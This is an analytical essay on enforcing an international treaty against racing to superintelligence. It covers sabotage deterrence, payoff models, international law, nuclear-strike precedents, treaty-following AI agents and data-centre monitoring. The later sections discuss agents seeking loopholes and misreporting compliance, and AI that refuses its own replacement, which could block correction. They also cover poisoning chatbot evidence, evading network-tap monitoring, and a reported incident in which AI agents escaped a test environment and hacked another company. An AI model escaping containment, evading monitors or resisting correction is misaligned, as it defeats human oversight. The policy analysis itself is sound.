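If D is 1,000, I is 10 and the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. In the same model, there is no credible second strike in a race to AGI, because a leader whose AGI obeyed it would dominate the others in every domain. Rivals therefore have to sabotage the project before it is finished.

### How sabotage could back a treaty

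Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break an AI treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM's threats and inspections as "scaffolding" for agreements that the parties can enforce.

A treaty could also fix a weakness in MAIM. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, objected that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid the attack. A treaty on sharing control would give that state something in return for stopping.

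Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to Norland, a treaty is worth 50 to it, and Norland's rivals would stop its project with probability m if they tried. If they try, racing is worth 100(1 − m) to Norland, which is less than the treaty's 50 whenever m is above one half.

The rivals also have to be willing to act. Suppose that Norland's success would cost them 50, and that sabotage carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that would cost them 200. They then expect to lose 20 by acting and to gain 50m, so they act only if m is above 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens as Norland's defences improve:

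| Chance that sabotage works | Rivals' expected benefit | Do they act? | Value of racing to Norland | Does Norland keep the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| 60% | 30 | Yes | 40 | Yes |
| 45% | 22.5 | Yes | 55 | No |
| 30% | 15 | No | 100 | No |

Better defences weaken the threat of sabotage in two ways. If they cut sabotage's chance of success to 45 per cent, Norland's rivals would still attempt it, but Norland would rather risk it than stay in the treaty. The rivals could keep Norland in by raising its share of the prize above 55 per cent. If the chance of success fell to 30 per cent, the rivals wouldn't attempt sabotage, and Norland would stay only if it got the whole prize. The threat gives Norland a good reason to sign early, but also a reason to strengthen its defences afterwards.

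The treaty could ban underground data centres, just as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. If Norland needed three years to bury one and the treaty required one year's notice of withdrawal, its rivals would have plenty of time to respond. But the United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build the missile defences that the treaty restricted.

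Cyber defences are harder to limit. A company can improve them quickly and secretly, and it also needs them against criminals. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the strongest security, because this would let rivals see more and make them less likely to resort to missiles. It would also make the models easier for everyone else to steal.

If AI projects did become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI*. Even that threat works only for a limited time because, as Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could prevent the attack.

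### Knowing when to act

A state that counts its rival's chips and data centres may still misjudge how close the rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers used new algorithms to build it with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed, and it surprised senior US officials.

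Governments could attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack needlessly. Or it might overlook a new way of designing models until China had already won. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, because attacking a harmless project may seem less bad than being permanently dominated.

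Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to press rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular because the threat is meant to secure inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without them.

A treaty could break this circle, since the parties would accept inspectors in return for their share of the benefits. But a party that withdrew could expel the inspectors, and the others would have to rely on spies again just when they most needed to know what it was doing.

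The critics also doubt that anyone could say at what point an AI project should be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They expect getting from there to superintelligence to take months or years. MIRI thinks this could happen too quickly for anyone to respond, and that waiting for a recursion leaves almost no room for error. AI also takes over research gradually, so Norland could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

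Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

This may work for an attack on a power grid, which is sudden and obvious, but it is harder to apply to gradual research. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such a line would suit a treaty because Norland would struggle to explain why it had ten times as many chips as it had agreed to, whereas it could argue for months about whether its research was "fully autonomous".

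### How much would sabotage achieve?

MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. An attack designed for one data centre might not work on another with different equipment. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both still made progress, but more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

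According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend time and money on defences instead of research. If it fortified its project, refused to negotiate and ignored the first acts of sabotage, it would also give its rivals much clearer evidence of its intentions.

How much a delay helps depends on how far ahead Norland is. A six-month delay would let its nearest rival overtake it if Norland were three months ahead, but if Norland were two years ahead, the delay would only give the other parties six more months to agree on what to do. A treaty should therefore ensure that sanctions and negotiators are ready before any sabotage begins.

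### Would sabotage start a war?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also think intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They say the two sides would watch each other obsessively, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

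Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat as a successful deterrent, but it is also a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might let an American training run continue rather than risk nuclear retaliation for disrupting it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that frightened states might attack each other anyway, and that it would be better if those states had first discussed their limits and started with mild measures. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so if the alternative is a treaty that relies on milder penalties than sabotage.

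Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A treaty could matter here, because a training run that violated it would no longer look harmless.

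Delaney has put rough numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader. There is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to cause a delay of at least six months. If that happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. On that estimate, sabotage is a serious possibility but a weak basis for a treaty.

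Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps that never give one country absolute dominance. If so, protecting data centres would ease tensions. But if one state did gain a decisive lead, the others would have helped remove one of the few ways to stop it.

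### What the law allows

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Existing law offers little support for this argument. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force authorised by the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

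Many governments accept that a state may use force to stop an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might give Norland decisive capability in four months hardly meets this test, particularly if Norland has threatened nobody.

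Milder sabotage may not count as force. Lawyers generally treat a cyberattack as force if it causes the kind of damage a bomb would, such as wrecked equipment or injured people. Slowing a training run probably falls below that level. It could still violate Norland's sovereignty, so the saboteurs would need a legal justification.

The law of countermeasures might justify the sabotage. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop violating international law. No general rule forbids building superintelligence, so at present there is no violation to respond to. A treaty would make building it a violation. Every other party could then claim to be injured by Norland's breach, since it would radically change the position of all of them.

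The International Law Commission set out the limits on countermeasures in 2001. Countermeasures may not involve force or the threat of it. They must be proportionate, aim to get the violator to comply, and as far as possible leave it able to do so. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Temporarily disrupting Norland's forbidden training run might meet these conditions, but blowing up the data centre would not.

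The other parties' right to take countermeasures gives Norland a legal reason to withdraw openly instead of cheating. Once its withdrawal took effect, building superintelligence would not break any promise, and its former partners could no longer use countermeasures to stop it.

The parties could try to solve this by consenting to sabotage in advance. A state's consent normally makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, so a treaty could allow a joint body to interrupt a party's training runs after finding a breach. The treaty could also keep that consent in force for two years after a party withdraws, just as some investment treaties keep protecting investments after a withdrawal.

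Advance consent to force is much more controversial. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to restore the constitutional order the treaty had set up in Cyprus. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Many lawyers think a state must still consent when the operation takes place. If they are right, one Norland government's promise to accept an attack might be worthless once the next government revoked it.

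Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through an unlawful threat of force. If Norland signed because its rivals had threatened to bomb its data centres, it could later argue that it had never been bound. Economic pressure does not normally void a treaty, so negotiators would be wise to use that instead.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

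Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. States have attacked or sabotaged several nuclear programmes, with very different results.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied new Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route to a bomb but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

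Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A strike can evidently end a programme if the target has few other facilities and little capacity to start again, but that would not describe the United States or China.

Stuxnet shows the limits of covert sabotage. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported internal US government estimates that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Some experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Iran replaced the broken machines and later installed thousands more.

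The attacks of June 2025 were far more destructive. Israel began bombing on 13 June and the United States joined about a week later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's other uranium enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. An early US intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* found that the strikes had not eliminated the programme and that rebuilding it was ultimately a political decision.

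The attackers went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026, so they were evidently not satisfied for long. After three months of war, Reuters (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* quotes officials and experts as saying that the strikes had slowed the programme significantly.

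The strikes also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Before June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can no longer account for it. As of November 2026, Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites or visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

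The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that Iran had declared three of the sites the United States bombed and placed them under IAEA safeguards. In March 2025, US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. A government asked to declare its data centres under an AI treaty could reasonably worry that it was giving its rivals a list of targets, and it might leave a few out.

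None of these countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China tested its first bomb, and decided against it. Attacking an AI project in either country today would be far more dangerous, although covert cyber sabotage might be less risky.

The delay might matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because a few months could decide who leads an intelligence explosion. But if Norland responded as Iran has, it would keep inspectors out of the sites its rivals had attacked, and nobody could check whether it was continuing elsewhere with copies of its models. A treaty that allowed sabotage would need to require that inspectors return soon after an attack, and give Norland some assurance that letting them in would not lead to another.

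## Why a dominant state might keep its word

Threats to sabotage a project or destroy data centres raise pC, the expected punishment for breaking a treaty, but they do little once Norland has decisive capability. Norland might still satisfy the compliance inequality, (1 − s)V ≤ pC + R, if the prize V were worth less than it looks, if its treaty share s already gave it nearly everything it wanted, or if it put a high enough value R on keeping its word. Some researchers would also build the promise into Norland's AI to make the treaty hard for the country's leaders to break.

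### A prize that could harm the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume, as the usual argument for racing does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They then ask what else would follow. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. The AI might escape its makers' control, and by assumption it could defeat any army. Even if it didn't escape, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own parliament and courts.

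They conclude that each state would rather refrain than race, provided that the other refrains too. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state refrains | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

(The printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but the argument only works with them in this order.) If the rival refrains, the state gets 10 by refraining and only 2 by racing. If the rival races, the state does slightly better by racing too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

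With these numbers, a state needs very little trust in its rival. If q is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so refraining is better whenever q is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even very imperfect inspections could be enough, and that a treaty between rational states would probably not need much enforcement.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, and therefore on how likely the winner is to lose control. Suppose that superintelligence is worth W to a state that controls it and nothing to a state that loses control of it, which happens with probability L. Leaving out war and coups, racing alone is worth (1 − L)W. If W is 20 and L is 90 per cent, racing alone is worth 2, as in the table. If L is only 10 per cent, it is worth 18, and each state would race even if it were sure that the other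 would refrain. The trust dilemma would then have become a prisoner's dilemma, a change that happens when L falls to 50 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that it is more likely if the assumption that motivates the race is correct, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. They also assume that states mainly want to survive. Such a state might value sole control no more than the safety it already has under the treaty. W would then be 10, and any risk of losing control would make racing the worse choice. A state that wanted to dominate the others would accept a much larger risk.

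A state that fears losing control of superintelligence might still build it if it distrusts its rival. In one example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. The United States considers a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead. Inspections that cut the 20 per cent chance to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

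The shared danger is a weaker reason to comply after a breakthrough. If Norland has controlled a superintelligence for a year, its leaders will probably think L is small, and they no longer have to fear a war. The danger of a coup remains, but it would not worry the people who would carry it out.

But Norland might gain decisive capability from AI that still falls short of superintelligence, and be afraid to build superintelligence itself. It would then have less reason to race than any other state, because it could stop its rivals by itself and be sure of the 10 in the table. Fear could therefore keep a dominant state from breaking a ban on superintelligence, though it wouldn't make that state share control of the AI it already had.

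### What abundance makes cheap

Superintelligence might also make its owner so rich that it would lose little by sharing. This argument assumes that extra wealth becomes less useful as a country gets richer, so V grows more slowly than the economy. If V grew in proportion to the economy, a prize a thousand times larger would also make (1 − s)V, the part that Norland could seize by breaking the treaty, a thousand times larger.

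How much this helps depends on how quickly the usefulness of wealth levels off. Let x be Norland's wealth as a multiple of what it has today, and suppose that a treaty requires it to give away half:

| Value that Norland puts on wealth x | Loss from giving away half today | Loss when 1,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 500 |
| ln x | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 − 1/x | 1 | 0.001 |

The argument clearly works on the bottom row, where Norland soon has almost all the benefit money can bring, but it fails completely on the top row. Leaders who wanted to settle as much of space as possible might be on the top row, since they could always use more. On the middle row, giving away half hurts just as much as before, but giving away a fixed sum hurts less as Norland gets richer. A Norland a thousand times richer could give away an amount equal to its entire present economy with a loss of only 0.001.

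Poorer countries could gain a great deal from promises that cost Norland little. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times what the world produces now.

But some goods would stay scarce. Patell and Guest consider having the United States place assets with a third party, to be forfeited if it attacks its rivals' sovereignty. Because money might become too plentiful to matter, they suggest prized historical artifacts as one possibility, though few governments would give up world dominance to recover them.

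Status and military security matter more, and both depend on how a country compares with others. Only one country can be the most powerful, and AI that makes a neighbour safer may make Norland feel less safe. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. A government that thinks this way might pay its neighbours generously and still refuse to let them catch up.

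Suppose that 70 of the prize's 100 units are wealth and the other 30 are supremacy. Norland would lose only 1 unit of value by giving up 40 per cent of the wealth, because it has more than it can use, but it would lose all 30 by sharing control. In the earlier example, Norland expected to lose 8 through punishment after its breakthrough. It would therefore keep a treaty that required it to share only wealth, since 1 is less than 8, and break one that also required it to share control, since 31 is more.

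Abundance is therefore a fairly good reason to expect a winner to share income, but a poor reason to expect it to share power. Even the income would be insecure, because if no one could punish Norland, it could stop paying over any small quarrel unless it put at least some value on its promise. The recipients might have no way to object, even if they were richer than anyone is today.

### Why the strongest state tied its hands in 1945

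Norland might keep its word because it wants other countries to accept its power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what states do when winning a major war suddenly makes them far more powerful than anyone else. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or set up institutions that limit its own power so that they willingly join an order that suits the winner.

The United States came closest to limiting its own power through institutions after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for international finance, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. It gave up some freedom of action and some immediate gains in return for rules it liked and partners committed to them, an arrangement that could outlast its peak of power. European governments were eager for commitments because they feared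 both American domination and American withdrawal. American democracy made the promises easier to believe, since foreigners could see how Washington made decisions and try to influence them.

Ikenberry says a constitutional order among states limits the "returns to power". As in a country with a constitution, the losers can accept a defeat because the winner can't use it to gain a permanent advantage. A treaty on superintelligence would have to give the states that lose the race the same assurance.

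The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that a larger gap in power should make an institutional settlement more likely, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and the others have more to fear without a deal. If this held for AI, its breakthrough would make Norland more willing to accept limits.

Ikenberry's other cases are less encouraging. Britain tried something similar in 1815, but most of the powers involved were not democracies and could not bind themselves convincingly. An American attempt failed in 1919, which Ikenberry blames largely on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the poor use of American power. Even in 1945, the United States tried to commit others while keeping itself as free as possible.

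The Soviet threat also makes the 1945 case hard to interpret, because it gave the allies a strong reason to stay together regardless of the institutions. Ikenberry replies that the order survived the Soviet Union's collapse. This supports his argument, though Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises *After Victory* as a first step but remains sceptical that "binding institutions" have the effects Ikenberry attributes to them. The United States, with no equal left, also withdrew from the ABM Treaty and invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. *Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisits the argument in light of the Iraq War and China's rise.

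### Would it still need consent?

In 1945 the United States had practical reasons to want other countries' consent. Ruling Western Europe and Japan by force would have been expensive, the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union, and its share of world power was likely to fall as other countries recovered. A state with decisive capability might have none of these reasons. It could use machines to police other countries cheaply, it would face no rival strong enough to make allies necessary, and its lead might never shrink.

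A dominant state could still value its reputation. Patell and Guest think it would probably still lose something by breaking a promise, because its leaders might prefer being admired for bringing prosperity to being hated as tyrants. But they doubt that this alone would make its promises credible. In the earlier example, Norland would have needed to value keeping its word at 32 when the prize was worth 100. They add that American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it.

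Domestic law could raise R by requiring more people to agree before a leader acts. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a bigger role in decisions to use force, but such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

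Ikenberry's argument applies better to a state that is far ahead but unsure how long its lead will last. If Norland's leaders think their rivals will catch up in five years, they have good reason to accept limits now in exchange for rules that will protect Norland later. The other parties should seek those limits while Norland's leaders are still unsure. They should also worry that AI could let a small group in Norland escape the control of parliament and courts, because Norland's promise would then lose the democratic backing that made American commitments easier to believe.

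### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government that wants to break a treaty today needs the help of soldiers, engineers and officials, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, point out that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) would remove this obstacle if they were loyal only to the government. Prison and foreign sanctions would not deter them. In experiments, machines complied with people's requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did.

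Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore propose agents that generally follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. The idea adapts "law-following AI", the subject of a 2025 workshop (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). Such agents would lower V in the inequality, because Norland couldn't easily seize the prize if the AI it depends on refused to help. They would also be safer than automated retaliation, since an agent that wrongly suspected a breach would only decline a task.

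To see how an agent would decide, suppose that a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Norland already has a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and an official tells an agent to train it further with another 9 × 10²³. Each run is below the cap, but together they exceed it. The agent would:

1. notice that the plan might breach the cap;
2. work out the plausible readings, which are that the cap applies to each run or to a model's total training;
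3. consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a treaty tribunal, if the text doesn't settle the matter, and rank the readings;
4. estimate the chance that the plan is a breach and compare it with the legal risk the treaty allows;
5. go ahead if the risk is low enough, or else refuse and perhaps suggest a smaller run.

If the agent put the chance of a breach at 80 per cent and the treaty allowed 10, it would refuse.

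### Whose reading of the treaty?

The Vienna Convention has rules for interpreting treaties, and the US State Department has on various occasions accepted the Convention as a statement of existing law. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 says the interpreter may consult the negotiating records. In the training example, the purpose of preventing superintelligence favours counting the total, because otherwise Norland could build a model of any size in small steps.

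Norland's lawyers could still defend the other reading. Maas and Olasunkanmi distinguish the best interpretation, which a neutral judge would choose, from one that is merely defensible and suits the client. They doubt that governments would deploy agents that ignored their interests when choosing between defensible readings. But if Norland's agents counted each run separately while other states' agents counted the total across runs, Norland would pull ahead while its agents sincerely reported full compliance.

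One remedy is a tribunal of human judges whose rulings every party's agents must follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases so that the agents have precedents before a dispute arises. Negotiators could also write a much longer and more detailed treaty than usual, since agents can read thousands of pages. Governments would still have to agree on all of it.

A state could also corrupt the evidence that agents consult. Because the parties' practice affects what a treaty means, a state might flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. Some chatbots then repeated its false stories in at least a third of tests. Agents could avoid much of this by accepting only authenticated records.

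AI systems were already fairly good at legal argument in 2025, when their written submissions earned average to superior marks in the Jessup international law competition for students. The judges found the submissions well organised but weaker in substantive analysis. In other tests, models could describe the right legal method without using it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that governments might not mind this, so long as AI agents kept reaching acceptable answers under hard testing.

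Loyal agents might also look for loopholes. An agent could reason that the treaty binds only states and so doesn't apply to it. Negotiators could prevent this by naming the agents in the text. It is harder to deal with a project divided among many agents, because each might correctly judge its own small task to be legal even if the tasks together amounted to a forbidden training run.

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a language model makes probabilistic inferences and doesn't reason as a person does. They say that what agents do depends on engineering choices, such as their instructions, their access to other systems and the code that runs them. Norland's government would control all of these for its own agents. A treaty would therefore have to cover the whole system, because a model that reliably refused in testing could behave differently once Norland changed the software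 around it.

### If Norland leaves or rewrites the treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how their proposal should deal with withdrawal. The simplest rule is that agents obey the treaty as long as it binds their state. Norland could then give notice, wait a year and order the same agents to build superintelligence, and they would have no legal reason to refuse.

This would still improve on the original example, in which Norland gained decisive capability only four months after giving notice. Treaty-following agents would refuse to do the forbidden research until the year was up, so the other parties would have all twelve months to respond, unless Norland could do the work with people or other AI.

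The treaty could also require agents to keep obeying certain duties for some years after a state withdraws. At the extreme, the agents could follow the original text forever, whatever Norland's legal position, which would in effect remove its right to leave. Norland's leaders would probably refuse to sign such a treaty, and with good reason, since nobody could correct a mistake in it.

Norland could try to change the meaning of the treaty instead. If it announced that the training cap no longer covered further training of existing models, its agents should ignore the announcement, because under Article 31 a later interpretation counts only if the parties agree on it. But a state with decisive capability might get the other eleven parties to agree. The agents would then treat the new interpretation as valid, unless the treaty required them to check whether Norland had obtained the agreement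 by threats. A tribunal could help them check, if Norland could not pressure its judges.

Norland might also replace the agents. Patell and Guest note that developers who have a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The agents could prevent their own replacement only if each generation of AI refused to help build a successor that lacked the same commitment. Nobody knows how to make that refusal last through many generations. A method that did so would also be dangerous, because it could stop people from correcting an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and it could preserve a dictator's instructions as easily as a treaty.

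## Whether a breach could be caught in time

If Norland's leaders got around any AI agents that refused to break the treaty, the other eleven parties would have to stop them. They would need to notice what Norland was doing, decide how to respond and carry out the response before Norland gained decisive capability. If these steps take n, d and r days, and Norland needs T days, the treaty protects the others only if

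n + d + r < T

In the running example, T is about 120 days. Parties that needed 20 days to notice, 30 to decide and 40 to respond would have a month to spare. If T were two weeks, they would be more than two months too late.

How long it takes to notice a breach depends on how Norland goes about it. Norland might announce that it is leaving the treaty, break the rules in a data centre that inspectors are watching, or break them in one that inspectors don't know about.

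### What a notice period buys

The notice periods in Finke's paper, Miotti's compute-cap treaty and MIRI's draft range from four months to twelve. Suppose that Norland needs four months of forbidden work to gain decisive capability. The table shows how long the others would have after its announcement:

| Notice period | Norland complies until it has left | Norland starts work on the day it gives notice | Norland secretly started three months earlier |
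|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke) | 8 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 6 months (compute-cap treaty) | 10 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 12 months (MIRI draft) | 16 months | 4 months | 1 month |

A longer notice period helps only if Norland keeps to the treaty while it waits. MIRI's Article XV would also take away Norland's chips during those months, but only if Norland cooperated or someone forced it to.

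The other parties can use the notice period to bargain or prepare sanctions, but not to catch up, because the treaty still binds them. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries restarted on the same day and the Americans needed four months to finish, China would reach the American starting point three months after the Americans had finished. The AI company Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence but doesn't give the gap in months.

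Finke bases the four-month notice period on how long data centres take to build, not on the seven-month lead. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows twelve months, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider could finish.

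Four months' notice is fairly short by historical standards. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements Finke compares require at least that much. Finke warns that four months could become too long if construction speeds up or if smaller data centres become able to reach the limit.

The right notice period therefore depends on why a state is leaving. A twelve-month period might force a member responding to an outsider to watch it train models for eight months, but a four-month period would let a member exploiting its own breakthrough leave the treaty sooner. Negotiators could set the period at twelve months and shorten it to four only if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large data centre.

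### How short could an intelligence explosion be?

The four-month figure is only an example. In his Forethought critique of Plan A, Davidson calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion could be if the deal collapsed.

The calculation uses two estimates by the AI Futures Project. The first is that the world's stock of computing power would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that, making it about 100 times larger by 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040. The second is that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

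A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion goes 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and a year shrinks to about two weeks. A ten-thousandfold increase is four steps, so the explosion goes 625 times faster and a year shrinks to 14 hours, which Davidson rounds to a day. Kokotajlo's own guess for 2033 is about a month, which is still very short for a treaty.

The 14 hours is only a rough figure. The starting figure of a year is a guess, nobody has tested the fivefold rule over such a large increase in compute, and some of the work may not speed up at all. If 5 per cent of the year's work took the same time however many chips Norland had, the explosion would take at least 18 days.

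Davidson also considers the possibility that a shortage of compute would keep AI research from accelerating itself in this way. If so, there would be no software-driven explosion without a deal, but Plan A's extra chips might make one possible. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one, so inspectors would have more places to watch and less time to react.

### A breach in a data centre that others watch

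Inspections every thirty days would be little use against a two-week intelligence explosion, because Norland could start just after one visit and finish two weeks before the next. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is one reason Plan A requires companies to publish logs of their research activity as it happens. Outsiders could then notice a breach almost at once, if the logs were complete and accurate.

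One way to check the logs is to record all the data that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps, devices on the centre's external cables that compute a short code, called a hash, for the data passing through. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash. An auditor can later ask for the data behind a particular hash, and a secure facility checks it without exposing the company's secrets.

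The cables that connect a data centre to the outside should be cheap to monitor. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the upfront cost at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's. Traffic between the machines inside is much heavier, and tapping it would probably have to start on a small scale.

Auditors wouldn't have to check every job. If they examined one in every thousand, chosen at random, Norland would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting away with 100 forbidden jobs, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting away with 5,000. A big training project would therefore be hard to hide for long. But these audits happen after the work is done, so if one took a month to produce a result, it could identify the winner of a two-week race only after the race was over.

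Davidson doubts that monitoring can be both fast and reliable when a government is trying to defeat it. Norland could tamper with the equipment, send information out through channels nobody had thought to monitor, or have millions of expert-level AIs look for weaknesses. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from helping to find these weaknesses, although the people who maintain the monitoring would need the same kind of help to improve it.

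An incident in July 2026 makes his worry more concrete. OpenAI's AI agents got past the technical barriers meant to contain them in a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, though they weren't trying to defeat treaty inspectors.

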